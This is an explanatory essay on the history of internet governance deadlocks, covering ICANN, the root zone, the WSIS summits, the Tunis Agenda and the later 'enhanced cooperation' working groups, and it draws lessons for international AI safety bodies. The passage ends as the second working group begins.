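# What Internet Governance's Deadlocks Predict for Multistakeholder AI Safety Bodies

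## What was being fought over on the internet, and which AI bodies face similar questions?

Internet governance means making and applying the shared rules, standards and procedures that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society (campaigners, academics and other groups outside government and business) all take part, and since the late 1990s they have argued over who should have final authority. The argument came to a head at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In its closing text on the subject, WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting with no decision-making power. They also promised one another "enhanced cooperation" but did not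 define it, and two later working groups could not agree on what it meant.

Governments, scientists and companies have since begun to build international bodies for artificial intelligence. Whether those bodies will also stall depends on why the internet talks did, and that depends on what the parties were fighting over, which at first was a list.

### The root zone

Every device on the internet has a number, its Internet Protocol (IP) address, and other devices need that number to reach it. People remember names better than numbers, so the domain name system translates one into the other. Take the website of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a Californian non-profit corporation that coordinates these names and addresses. Its name ends in .org. In ICANN's *Understanding the Internet's Root Server System* (2022), the corporation breaks the lookup into five steps:

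1. The visitor's laptop sends the name to a resolver, a computer (usually the internet provider's) that finds the matching number.
2. The resolver sends the name to a root server. Root servers hold information only about the last part of a name, the top-level domain, so the reply gives the whereabouts of the .org servers.
3. A .org server replies with the whereabouts of ICANN's own name server.
4. ICANN's server, which holds the full record, replies with the number 192.0.43.7.
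5. The resolver passes the number to the laptop, which can now connect.

Resolvers keep answers for a while, so most lookups skip the second step. But all of them depend on it in the end.

The root servers take their answers from a single master list of top-level domains, the root zone. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared it in *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) to an address book that covers only the top level of the system. In 2016 the root zone had more than 1,400 entries, including .com, .org and country codes such as .ca. Twelve organisations run the root servers, more than a thousand machines around the world that all hand out the same list.

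The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, gave the standard argument for having only one root list in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000). With two public roots, two people who use different internet providers could click on the same link and land on different sites. Their software could not detect the conflict, because it accepts the first answer it receives. Each domain, including the root, therefore needs a single maintainer. The board called this "a technical requirement, not a policy choice". The need for a single maintainer is indeed technical, but it does not determine who the maintainer should be.

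Once somebody keeps the list, replacing them is hard. A resolver finds the root servers through addresses its operator set up beforehand, and the board noted that these are often years out of date. Moving the world to a rival root would mean persuading a vast number of operators to change their settings more or less together. Some entrepreneurs set up alternative systems in the 1990s, such as AlterNIC and eDNS, but only a fraction of internet users could see them. No law forbade anyone to join, and GAO observed that users can still opt out of the common system. A user who does so risks losing touch with everybody who stays. The difficulty of switching gave the keeper of the list a strong position in any negotiation. The no-deal outcome (what each party is left with if talks fail) was that everyone went on using the list as it stood.

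The power that came with the list was partly commercial. Gutierrez (2003) explained in *Who Should Master the Domains?*, on the eve of the Geneva summit, that whoever keeps the list decides which top-level domains can exist. In 2001 ICANN approved seven new ones, including .info and .biz, and passed over 35 others, whose sponsors protested. Whoever edits the root zone could also, in principle, remove a country's domain, and websites and email under it would become unreachable as resolvers' stored answers expired. Strickling, the official responsible for the US government's role in its last years, told a Senate committee that the government's duties were "limited and clerical in nature", but other governments had to trust that this was true. The list does not control what websites contain, though much of the public alarm was about censorship. Milton Mueller, a scholar at the Georgia Institute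 of Technology who took part in these disputes, says in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that people saw the domain name system as the "one centralized point of control" and so brought to it their worries about the internet as a whole.

### Who did what in 2003

For its first decades, one man, Jon Postel, kept the list. He began as a graduate student in Los Angeles, under contracts with the US Defense Department, and continued for a quarter of a century. Commerce ended this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Domain Names* traces the trouble to 1995, when Network Solutions, the Virginia company with the sole right to register names in .com, began to charge for them. Trademark owners were already suing over names, and would-be competitors wanted a share of the market. In 1997 engineers, with the help of two UN agencies,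 drew up a plan for seven new top-level domains, but too few of the businesses concerned supported it.

The US government then set the terms itself. In *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications branch, called for a new private, non-profit corporation to take over managing internet names and addresses. It held that neither national governments "acting as sovereigns" nor intergovernmental organisations should take part. Some commenters on the draft complained that a headquarters in the United States would impose American law on the internet. NTIA answered that the corporation had to be based somewhere and that people would object to any other location too.

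The result was ICANN, which has a board with members from several countries, and councils and committees through which registries, businesses, users and governments advise it. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), the department kept "general oversight" of the project until ICANN proved itself. The agreement was to end in September 2000 but was still in force in September 2003, three months before the Geneva summit, when the two parties extended it to 2006. The department also reviewed each change to the root zone. In the procedure that GAO described, the operator of a top-level domain sent its request to ICANN, which checked it and forwarded it to the department. The department confirmed that ICANN had followed its own rules, then authorised a contractor, Verisign, to make the edit.

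ICANN was meant to keep governments out of the management of domain names, yet the US government oversaw it until 2016. Defenders of this arrangement called it stewardship. Mueller attributes the long delay in ending it to ICANN's chaotic early years, when few people trusted the corporation. ICANN had promised elected board members and then abolished the elections, and the US government felt it could not give up oversight.

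The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes the technical standards that computers use to communicate on the internet. Anyone may take part, as an individual rather than as a delegate of a country or company. Participants make decisions by "rough consensus and running code" (Alvestrand, 2004, *A Mission Statement for the IETF*), and they do not try to force anyone to use the resulting standards.

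Unlike ICANN, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states. At Marrakesh they adopted a resolution, *Management of Internet domain names and addresses* (2002), under which private bodies could handle technical tasks, while governments and intergovernmental organisations were responsible for matters of public interest, including security, competition rules, equal access and sovereignty. That list was broad enough for the ITU to claim much of ICANN's work.

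At a preparatory meeting in September 2003, China, India, South Africa, Brazil and Saudi Arabia backed a proposal that the ITU take over ICANN's responsibilities. According to the news agency IPS, China, Brazil and South Africa objected to ICANN's contracts with the US government, American influence over it, its use of English and the few seats it gave developing countries. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that without a change the world would continue to be "governed by California law". The chief American delegate, David Gross, told The Washington Times (2003) that the United States would fight to keep the arrangement "private-sector-led". The newspaper reported that the European Union sided with the United States and Japan against government interference, while observers consulted by Gutierrez saw Europe as a third camp that considered ICANN flawed but fixable.

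Mueller disliked ICANN's lack of accountability, but he disliked the proposed remedy, an intergovernmental ICANN, even more. In remarks that Gutierrez quoted, he said that states wanted this change so they could control ICANN, and would presumably shut civil society out. "The issue is the distribution of power, not nationality", he said. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German scholar who later sat on ICANN's board, recalled in CircleID (2015) that the delegates at Geneva did not even agree on what "internet governance" meant. They put the decision off to Tunis.

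### Who decides, and what comes out

The terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" recur throughout the dispute. In a multilateral arrangement, such as the ITU, only governments decide, usually with one vote or one veto each. In a multistakeholder arrangement, such as ICANN, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in the discussion or the decision. A conference where companies and campaigners may speak but only governments may adopt the text is multistakeholder in its discussion and multilateral in its decision, so its hosts can truthfully describe it as either.

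Supporters of the multilateral approach argue that governments answer for whole populations and that a poor country's vote counts as much as a rich one's. Defenders of the multistakeholder approach reply that states do not run the networks and often know little about them, and that some states would use a vote to silence their critics. Mueller, who favors the multistakeholder approach, grants that taking part costs time and money, so participants tend to be specialists and businesses with a stake in the outcome. The governments at WSIS endorsed both approaches. In one paragraph of the Tunis Agenda they said that the management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and in another they called for a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible". They also required the IGF to be both multilateral and multistakeholder.

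It also matters what a body is supposed to produce, because people often blame a body for failing to deliver something it wasn't set up to deliver. Discussion is the least binding product. Governments gave the IGF no oversight function and described it as non-binding, so it does what they asked even in a year when it decides nothing. ICANN and the IETF provide technical coordination. This creates no legal duty, but nearly everyone complies because a computer that ignores the common names and standards can no longer communicate.

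Soft commitments are promises without legal force, such as the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, or the declarations that leaders sign at summits. A government that breaks one risks embarrassment at most. Binding rules create a legal duty for those who accept them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is binding, but only on the states that ratify it. WSIS produced soft commitments and a place for discussion, but it wrote no binding rules and took over no technical coordination.

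### The AI bodies

An AI safety body, in the broad sense, is any international panel, dialogue, summit, network or industry forum that tries to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The United Nations has two. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 despite US opposition. It reports on the evidence but does not make policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations describes as a platform for governments and other stakeholders to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027.

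Outside the UN, AI summits have brought together heads of government and company leaders, first at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next is planned for Geneva in 2027. The summits usually produce a declaration. A network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, links government bodies that test advanced models and lets them compare their methods. This is the closest thing in AI to technical coordination, although a developer can ignore the results and its model will still work.

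The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices, and governments have no seat on it. China has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, since July 2025. In CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, Kleinwächter lists the proposal as one of the problems for the UN's own effort, since nobody has said how the two would fit together.

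Deadlock here means that the parties to a negotiation keep meeting but cannot agree on a decision, a mandate or an institution. The deadlock at WSIS had several likely causes. States disputed each other's sovereignty, and one of them held a resource that all the others needed. The parties disagreed about which stakeholders had a right to be heard, wrote vague mandates to cover their differences, and worked by consensus, which let any determined minority block the rest. If these were the real causes, AI bodies that share them should also stall and those that avoid them should do better, though either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

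Experts disagree about how far the internet is a guide to governing AI. Mueller thinks that "in many ways we're dealing with the same problem", a global infrastructure and territorial states too nationalistic to govern it together. Kleinwächter, a member of the UN working group that drafted the Tunis Agenda's definition of internet governance, wants its multistakeholder approach carried over to AI. But he told the UN in April 2026 that AI's risks are greater and more political, and that its systems can act with far more autonomy. He said AI therefore needs rules much more than the internet did, when governments could safely leave daily operations to engineers. A third difference is that AI systems don't need to consult a single list like the internet's root zone in order to work, so any hold the United States has over AI must rest on something else.

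## Why did the 2005 Tunis summit create a discussion forum and no governing body?

Governments put off the decision at Geneva and asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group to prepare for Tunis. Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who had led the Geneva talks on the subject, went on to run the group's secretariat. He later told a public meeting of the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) that creating the group had seemed "the easy way out".

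### Forty people and four models

The Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) had to define internet governance, identify the policy issues it covered, and work out who was responsible for what. It could also propose action "as appropriate". Its report (WGIG, 2005) lists 40 members under Nitin Desai, a UN special adviser. They included officials from Saudi Arabia, Iran, Cuba, Russia, Britain and Japan, the vice-chairman of ICANN's board, a policy manager from the International Chamber of Commerce and a consultant from Port of Spain. All sat in a personal capacity and on an equal footing.

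No US official was among them, so the one government that authorised changes to the root zone took no part in drawing up the options for replacing it in that role. IP-Watch, a news service on intellectual property, reported that Washington had stayed out to avoid having to agree to the final report. A few members worked in the United States, but for private organisations.

The group met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005 and also held open consultations. In its *Background Report* (2005), it counted 182 written comments from 105 contributors. Desai admitted that the openness had made him nervous, but he decided that it had helped because it kept reminding members what people outside the room thought. In his preface to the members' book, *Reforming Internet Governance*, he called the group "an experiment that worked".

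Some people in the debate thought that only names and addresses needed governing, and that contracts were enough for this. Others wanted to include the internet's social and economic effects and to use treaties as well. The group took the broad view, and governments adopted its definition at Tunis almost unchanged. The definition gives governments, the private sector and civil society a part "in their respective roles". That phrase probably made the definition easier for everyone to accept, because it included all three without specifying what any of them could decide.

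Desai estimated that 70 or 80 per cent of the policy issues on the group's list had nothing to do with ICANN. They included spam, cybercrime, privacy and the cost to poor countries of connecting to distant networks. But the first item on the priority list was "unilateral control by the United States Government" over the root zone.

Everybody in the group agreed on one proposal, to create a new forum, preferably linked to the United Nations, where anybody could raise any issue. Governments, companies and campaigners had no global place to discuss internet policy together, and organizations such as the OECD left out most developing countries. The forum could make recommendations but would have no power over other institutions.

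The members also agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in governing the internet, but they could not agree on what should take the place of the US role. They offered four models instead. (The host-country agreement in the third would limit a government's legal power over an international organisation based on its soil.)

| Model | Who oversees | What happens to the US role | Where ICANN sits |
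|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global Internet Council | A council of governments from each region, anchored in the UN, with business and civil society as advisers | The council takes it over | Answers to the council |
| 2. No new overseer | Nobody; governments might get a stronger advisory committee inside ICANN | Left unaddressed | Stays as it is |
| 3. International Internet Council | A government-led council for matters of national interest, with business and civil society as advisers | Ends by implication, since no government may be pre-eminent | Stays in place under a host-country agreement; the council handles policy in its field |
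| 4. Three new bodies | A committee appointed by a government-led policy council | The committee takes it over | Becomes a "World" ICANN, led by business and linked to the UN |

Desai insisted that the report was unanimous and that all four models changed the status quo. Both statements were true, but the members could be unanimous without agreeing on a model. They never voted on the models, and Desai refused to say who preferred which. He told the meeting in July 2005 that he was only a marriage broker presenting four equally beautiful brides. The group's press release, *Independent Group Submits Report on Internet Governance* (2005), acknowledged that the group offered four models because it had been "unable to agree on a single model".

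Geist (2005), in *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*, considered which of the group's four models governments might accept. He thought the United States would refuse models 1 and 4, and he suspected that few other countries would accept model 2, which had no oversight of ICANN. That left model 3. Geist, a Canadian law professor, thought it could be the basis of a bargain in which the United States made concessions on country domains, where it might be comfortable with some change. His reasoning was otherwise sound, but it assumed that the United States needed a deal.

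### The United States stays put and Europe moves

Two weeks before the group published its report, the US government announced its position in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005), dated 30 June. It promised to do nothing that might harm the system and said that it would "therefore maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone. Many people had expected it to hand this role to ICANN when their agreement ran out in September 2006. ICANN's president and chairman both told IP-Watch that the statement was in the present tense and only described how things stood, but the sentence about the root zone is in the future tense.

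Negotiators then met in Geneva from 19 to 30 September, with more than 1,900 people attending and 152 states represented. A US mission cable, published by Scoop as *WSIS PrepCom III Meets in Geneva; Leaves Key Issues Unresolved* (2005), gives a partisan but detailed account. It describes a dispute between "evolutionary" change to the existing system and a new mechanism under the UN. It also records a "surprise move" by the European Union, until then an ally of the United States. The EU proposed what it called a new cooperation model, and Iran, Cuba, Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia promptly backed it.

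The European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper* (2005) was milder than the cable suggested. According to the cable, the EU wanted to give an intergovernmental body much of the internet's management, including technical matters. The proposed model would not replace existing institutions, and it would involve governments only "at the level of principles", not in daily operations. A separate forum would allow the exchange of information but have no oversight role. The idea was not entirely new, as the European Union (2005) had already used the phrase "new cooperation model" in written comments dated 1 August. However, the proposal's principles would have covered the procedures for changing the root zone, and the United States had declared three months before the proposal that it would keep its role in those changes. American officials exaggerated the proposal, but they were right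 that it was aimed at their control of the root zone.

The same meeting showed how much the "multistakeholder" side of the process depended on states. The secretariat had refused to admit Human Rights in China, a US-based campaign group, because it would not disclose its anonymous donors. When the United States asked the meeting to admit the group anyway, China called for a vote on whether governments should discuss the matter. They voted 52 to 35 against discussing it, with 35 abstentions. Another 70 countries were counted as absent, though many of their delegates were in the room and chose not to answer.

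### What the other governments asked for

By the end of September, nine delegations or regional groups had submitted proposals on what should follow the summit. China was not named on any of them, though it had long argued for more government control.

Brazil complained the loudest about the existing system. Its opening statement, which Afonso (2005) circulated in *Brazil's statement*, summed up that system as "Lack of Legitimacy", because "only one nation decides on behalf of us all". Behind the complaint was a fear that the United States could take Brazil off the internet. Mario Teza, a Brazilian representative, told Camacho (2005) in *Brazilian internet management model to be discussed at Tunis* that this was possible, although he granted that the United States had never done it because the result would be a world crisis. However, Brazil's (2005) proposal for the closing section asked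 only for a UN-linked forum with the power to make recommendations, in wording taken mostly from the working group.

Iran's *Follow-up Arrangements* (2005) went much further, proposing that governments immediately decide to establish a council anchored in the UN. The council would have supervised additions to and deletions from the root zone, helped negotiate treaties and had authority over ICANN. The Arab Group (2005) supported the forum but warned that a forum "would not be enough". It also wanted a council, and regarded model 1 as meeting the minimum requirements.

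In WSIS's *African Common Position on Internet Governance* (2005), African governments called for a gradual ("progressive") process that would internationalise the management of the root servers and give governments a part in decisions on internet policy. Unlike Iran, they wanted oversight to be "multi stakeholder". They also wanted the forum to meet by the end of March 2006.

Argentina (2005), supported by Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, Mexico and others, used nearly the same sentence as the African proposal about the need for a process towards a new framework, but called the process "evolutionary" rather than "progressive". Delegates spent much of their time in Tunis arguing over those two adjectives. Argentina wanted a stronger role for governments inside ICANN and a forum that would be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". The United States had said in September that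 it would rather use existing institutions than create a forum, but it took an interest in this version.

The opponents of the existing arrangement therefore agreed that one country had too much power but disagreed about the remedy. Iran and the Arab Group wanted a council of governments, the EU wanted governments to set principles, and African states wanted shared oversight later. On 30 September the chairman of the negotiations, Masood Khan of Pakistan, tried to combine these positions in an unofficial paper, *Chair's "Food for Thought"* (WSIS, 2005). It started with the EU's cooperation model, followed after a transition by an "examination" of whether to set up an intergovernmental council. The US mission reported to Washington that the paper had no status and had only added to the confusion.

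### The letter

On 7 November, nine days before the summit opened, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, whose government held the EU presidency. They called the governance and stability of the internet "of paramount importance to the United States". Dawn's *US-EU spat could break up Web* (2005) reported from Tunis that they asked the EU to "reconsider its new position". JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) said the letter "may have been instrumental". *Read the letter from Condoleeza that won the internet governance battle*, from the technology site The Register, went further. It reported that European diplomats had privately admitted the letter's influence, and that the EU never raised its proposal in the summit meetings again.

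The drafts support part of this. Khan's September paper contained both a council and a new cooperation model. WSIS's *Chair's Paper* (2005), which Khan presented on 14 November, dropped the council and reduced the cooperation model to "enhanced cooperation in the future, building on existing structures", as one would expect if the EU had retreated. But Iran and the Arab Group had demanded the council, and the United States would have blocked it with or without a letter. A delegation that the draft does not identify was also still asking for "a new cooperation model" on the last day of talks. The letter probably weakened the EU's resolve but is unlikely to have decided the outcome alone.

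### Three days in Tunis

The talks resumed at midday on Sunday 13 November, and the summit was due to open that Wednesday. According to WSIS's *Report of the Resumed Session of the Third Meeting* (2006), Khan's subcommittee met seven times in three days to consider the nine proposals and his September paper. Non-governmental participants spoke at nearly every session. The delegates went through Khan's new text six times. They had to settle everything by Tuesday evening so that staff could prepare the documents overnight.

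Diplomats put square brackets around words that they have not agreed on, so a bracketed draft is a fair map of a quarrel. By the second version of the *Chair's Paper* (2005), also dated 14 November, they had bracketed even the sentence "The security and stability of the Internet must be maintained." Nobody wanted an unstable internet, but the United States had given stability as its reason for keeping control of the root zone. They also disagreed on the following points:

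- whether enhanced cooperation would involve "discussion" of the internet's critical resources or "discussion [and decisions]"
- whether the UN Secretary-General or the Internet Society, a private non-profit body, would convene the forum
- whether the ITU would house it
- whether change would be "evolutionary" or "progressive"

On the last day, the *Chair's Paper* (2005) still contained five versions of one sentence about the future. In one, governments saw a need to "initiate a process towards establishment of a new" mechanism. In another, they wanted "ongoing and active evolution of the existing framework". Khan proposed a compromise, and the final sentence, paragraph 61 of the Tunis Agenda, went further in combining the positions. Governments would "initiate, and reinforce, as appropriate" a process that "could envisage" new mechanisms "where justified" and so spur the evolution of the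 current arrangements. Delegates could read this as promising a new institution or as endorsing the existing ones.

The negotiators settled other disputes by leaving out the contested language. An earlier draft had thanked the one government that authorised root zone changes, the United States. Brazil, in a compilation of comments published by the ITU, had asked for a declaration that no government should be pre-eminent. The final text contains neither. The Tunis Agenda's paragraphs on internet governance never mention the United States, ICANN or the root zone, the subjects of the dispute.

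### What they agreed

In paragraph 35a, the governments at WSIS affirmed that authority over internet policy "is the sovereign right of States". They also described roles for the private sector in "the technical and economic fields" and for civil society, "especially at community level". This reaffirmed what they had said at Geneva two years earlier, and it was a victory for governments that regarded ICANN as a usurper. But it did not create a body through which governments could use their authority together.

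In paragraph 55, however, governments recognised that "the existing arrangements for Internet governance have worked effectively", with the private sector leading daily operations. Delegates had bracketed this sentence as disputed until the last day. In paragraph 60, they also agreed that current mechanisms did not adequately address many international issues, so both defenders and critics of ICANN could quote the text.

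Paragraphs 67 to 72 cover both the forum and the promise of enhanced cooperation, but they are much more precise about the forum. Governments named the UN Secretary-General as convenor, set a date of the second quarter of 2006 and listed twelve tasks, including discussing critical internet resources and making recommendations "where appropriate", which Brazil had wanted. They also arranged a review within five years, and Greece offered to host the first meeting in Athens.

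In paragraph 68 of the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised that all governments "should have an equal role and responsibility". An earlier draft had read "have", and adding "should" turned a claim of existing right, which would have made the US role illegitimate, into a hope. In paragraph 69 they recognised the need for enhanced cooperation to enable governments "on an equal footing" to carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy, but not in daily technical matters. Negotiators had removed the phrase "building on existing structures", which helped those who wanted something new, and the words "[and decisions]", which helped those who opposed it.

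Paragraph 70 kept part of the EU's proposal. The EU had asked for "the development and application of globally applicable public policy principles". At Tunis, governments dropped "application" and agreed to "the development of globally applicable principles" on policy issues about critical resources. Organisations responsible for essential internet tasks, in practice chiefly ICANN, only had to help create an environment in which those principles could be developed.

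Paragraph 71 was supposed to get enhanced cooperation under way by the end of March 2006, but it contains two starting points. The Secretary-General would start "the process towards enhanced cooperation", and "relevant organizations" should also "commence a process". Governments did not specify whether this was one process or two, who would chair the work, what it should produce, or how to judge its success, and they never agreed on these points afterwards.

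Under paragraph 77, the forum "would have no oversight function", would not replace any existing institution, and would be "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding", a phrase taken word for word from Argentina. Civil society won the addition of "multi-stakeholder" to the forum's description, which earlier drafts had lacked, but lost equal footing in the last hours. Khan's drafts had let all participants take part "on an equal footing", as the working group had recommended. In the final text, only governments have an equal footing, and only with one another.

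Each side could therefore claim a gain. The United States kept control of the root zone, over which the forum had no authority. Brazil, China, Iran and the Arab states got written recognition of sovereignty and equality among governments, and a UN process that might yet lead to a council. African governments got their forum, a few months later than they had asked, and a promise to maximise the participation of developing countries. The EU could point to its principles. Companies and campaigners got a UN meeting that was open to them.

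### A compromise or a postponement?

This was arguably a sensible compromise. Governments created the one institution that all 40 members of the working group had supported. The United States made a concession, since in September it had not wanted a new forum. Others conceded more, but they got a text they could cite later, and UN officials had told IP-Watch in July that the forum could evolve into a basis for negotiations. Desai also argued for keeping the arrangements loose, saying that if the group had asked the same questions five years earlier, it would almost certainly have reached the wrong answers, because the internet had changed so much. By the same reasoning, a council designed in 2005 might also have become outdated.

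This account is flawed because delay did not harm all parties equally. The US government would keep approving changes to the root zone whether the talks collapsed or ended in a vague agreement. Governments at Tunis only postponed the question of oversight, and because someone had to manage the root zone in the meantime, every point they left open in practice kept the existing arrangement in place.

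The summit's non-binding output is a weak explanation for the lack of a governing body, because a non-binding text was enough to set up the forum and could have set up a council in the same way had everyone wanted one. The US mission had noted in September that the document would be non-binding, and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was disappointed in advance. Its *Additional Comments on Internet Governance and the WGIG Report* (2005) demanded "practical, binding decisions". Countries other than the United States were also divided. Argentina's supporters preferred to improve the existing institutions, and those who wanted change had no common plan for replacing them. Because the summit worked by consensus, American refusal was enough to prevent a council, but the proposal might have failed without it.

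*Jefferson Rebuffed*, a paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, suggests that the United States also lost something by getting its way. It argues that the EU had offered a "constitutional moment", a chance to internationalise the system based on the internet community's own values, and that the United States rejected it for fear of China's growing influence. That may overrate the EU's proposal, which was two pages long and did not specify how governments would exercise their new role. But the general point is fair, because by keeping control of the list the United States left the main grievance against it unresolved, and gave the governments that shared the grievance a phrase, "enhanced cooperation", that they could use to raise it again.

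## Why did governments never agree on what "enhanced cooperation" meant?

At Tunis, governments wanted enhanced cooperation under way by the end of March 2006, and the UN started on time. According to BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation*, an unsigned online history of the phrase, the Secretary-General asked his special adviser to consult on how to proceed, then reported that the consultations had begun and that their outcome would follow. No outcome that governments could agree on followed. They continued discussions until 2018, through two working groups and nine formal meetings, and still disagreed about what they had promised.

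### Two readings of the same paragraphs

Some governments read paragraphs 69 to 71 of the Tunis Agenda as promising a new body in which they would decide internet policy as equals. Others read them as promising only that existing organisations would cooperate better with each other and with everyone who had a stake in the internet.

The case for a new body starts with paragraph 69, where cooperation is meant to "enable" only governments, and "on an equal footing". The need was for cooperation "in the future", so presumably governments did not have it yet. The claim of sovereign authority in paragraph 35a supports this case, as does the call in paragraph 68 for public policy developed "by governments in consultation with all stakeholders", since consultation leaves the decision to governments.

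The case for existing bodies rests on paragraphs 70 and 71. Cooperation would proceed "using relevant international organizations", which would start the process and submit "annual performance reports", so they would have to exist already. All stakeholders would take part. Most importantly, neither paragraph mentions a new body. The negotiators described the IGF precisely a few lines later, so they could have done the same for a council had they wanted one.

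Supporters of a new body replied that the forum could not be the answer, since governments had promised enhanced cooperation separately. ITU's *The Enhanced Cooperation Process* (2013) records that the ITU's members accepted this separation in 2010, when they recognised the forum and enhanced cooperation as "two distinct processes". That wording supports the claim that governments were owed something as governments, but a distinct process does not require a new organisation.

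According to BTW Media, some answers to a 2013 UN questionnaire took a middle position, that existing organisations should give governments a more equal say. This interpretation fits the phrase "enhanced cooperation" at least as well as the other two, but it leaves open what a more equal say would mean in a body like ICANN, where governments advise but do not vote.

### India's committee and the Dubai treaty

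In 2009 the Secretary-General reviewed what organisations said they had done about enhanced cooperation. Nobody had set a common standard, so each organisation chose which of its activities to count. Some counted better access to their meetings, while critics answered that enhanced cooperation had not begun.

India made the most complete proposal for a new body. In October 2011 Dushyant Singh, a member of its parliament, asked the UN General Assembly to create a Committee for Internet-Related Policies. Fifty states, chosen for regional balance, would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year and report to the Assembly. Four advisory groups would represent civil society, business, international organisations, and the technical and academic community. The committee would develop international internet policy, help negotiate treaties, settle disputes, and oversee the bodies that run the internet's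 technical functions, including those that set standards.

India insisted that it did not want governments to control the internet. The oversight clause made that hard to believe, because the United States had refused at Tunis to accept a council with similar powers, and governments had agreed in paragraph 69 to stay out of daily technical matters. Companies and campaigners in India also objected. The General Assembly never adopted the plan, and by 2015 the Indian government had publicly endorsed the multistakeholder approach.

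The next attempt involved a binding treaty. In December 2012 the ITU's member states met in Dubai, at the World Conference on International Telecommunications, to revise a 1988 treaty on how national telephone networks connect and charge one another. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew the text. Four other provisions still divided the conference:

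- an article on the security of networks
- an article on unsolicited bulk electronic messages, in effect spam, which opponents feared governments would use to justify inspecting content
- a sentence in the preamble on states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which delegates adopted by 77 votes to 33
- a non-binding resolution on the internet, which repeated the Tunis line that all governments should have an equal role in its governance

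The chairman declared the resolution adopted late at night, after asking for a show of support that some delegates did not realise would decide the matter. The US delegation then announced that it could not sign the treaty, arguing that a telecommunications treaty should not cover internet policy.

Eighty-nine of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new treaty did so, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Brazil and South Africa. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and the members of the European Union. States that did not join the new treaty remained under the old one.

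### The first working group and its map

A week after Dubai, the General Assembly asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body of 43 states that reviews the results of WSIS, to set up a working group on enhanced cooperation. The commission had already held an open consultation on the subject in May 2012. *Briefing on the open consultation on enhanced cooperation on public policy issues* (2012), its record of the consultation, is 16 pages long, and 12 of those pages list the participants.

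Two groups followed. UNCTAD's *Fourth meeting of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2014) gives the formula for the first as four states from each of five regions, plus Switzerland and Tunisia as hosts of the summit, and five members from each kind of non-state participant. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, provides the commission's staff. The membership list in its *Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues* has the same proportions for the second group.

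| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 2013 to May 2014 | September 2016 to January 2018 |
| Chair | Peter Major, Hungary | Benedicto Fonseca Filho, Brazil |
| Governments | 22 | 22 |
| Others | 5 each from business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and intergovernmental organisations | The same |
| Task | Recommend how to "fully implement" the WSIS mandate | Recommend how to "further implement" enhanced cooperation |
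| Meetings | 4 | 5 |
| Recommendations | None | None |

Major's group sent out a questionnaire and sorted the answers. By February 2014 it had agreed on a few recommendations. Richard Hill, a former senior ITU official who wanted change, wrote in *UN Internet Governance Discussion* (2014) that these essentially encouraged everyone to keep talking and developing countries to join in. He reported that members disagreed even about whether this text was settled or whether "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The group met once more and gave up. Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (2014) lists the debates it left unresolved, including those over the respective roles of governments and others, and over the word "fully" in the mandate.

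The group did leave behind a list of international internet policy issues. In November 2013 it had set up a smaller team to compile the list, find out which organisations or agreements dealt with each issue, and identify the gaps. The team's spreadsheet covered 24 broad areas. The commission's staff continued the work after the group closed, and CSTD's *Mapping of international Internet public policy issues* (2015) counted more than 680 "mechanisms" across 41 issues, from the root zone to online education. It recorded whether each mechanism existed to discuss, decide or implement, and who could take part. It sorted the gaps into four kinds: missing knowledge, missing policies, weak implementation, and a lack of capacity among those who wanted to participate.

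This work was useful, but it could not settle the argument. Those who thought cooperation was already happening could point to the 680 mechanisms. India observed that the map also revealed many issues with no mechanism at all (Dickinson, 2015, *A mixed bag of results for Internet governance at CSTD 18th Session*). Counting mechanisms also could not establish whether governments took part in them as equals, which was the point of paragraph 69.

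The commission's member states could not agree what to do with the map. At their May 2015 meeting, they argued about cybersecurity, enhanced cooperation and even which past events belonged in a chronological list. Dickinson reports that, for the second year running, they reused the previous year's resolution with a few changes, and that they left the map out of it.

### The last night of the second working group

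In December 2015 the General Assembly held its ten-year review of WSIS. Governments acknowledged "some progress" on enhanced cooperation, noted their "divergent views" about it, and asked for a second working group. The group first met on 30 September 2016, the day the US government's contract over the root zone expired. Although this removed the oldest grievance in the dispute, the group still failed to agree.

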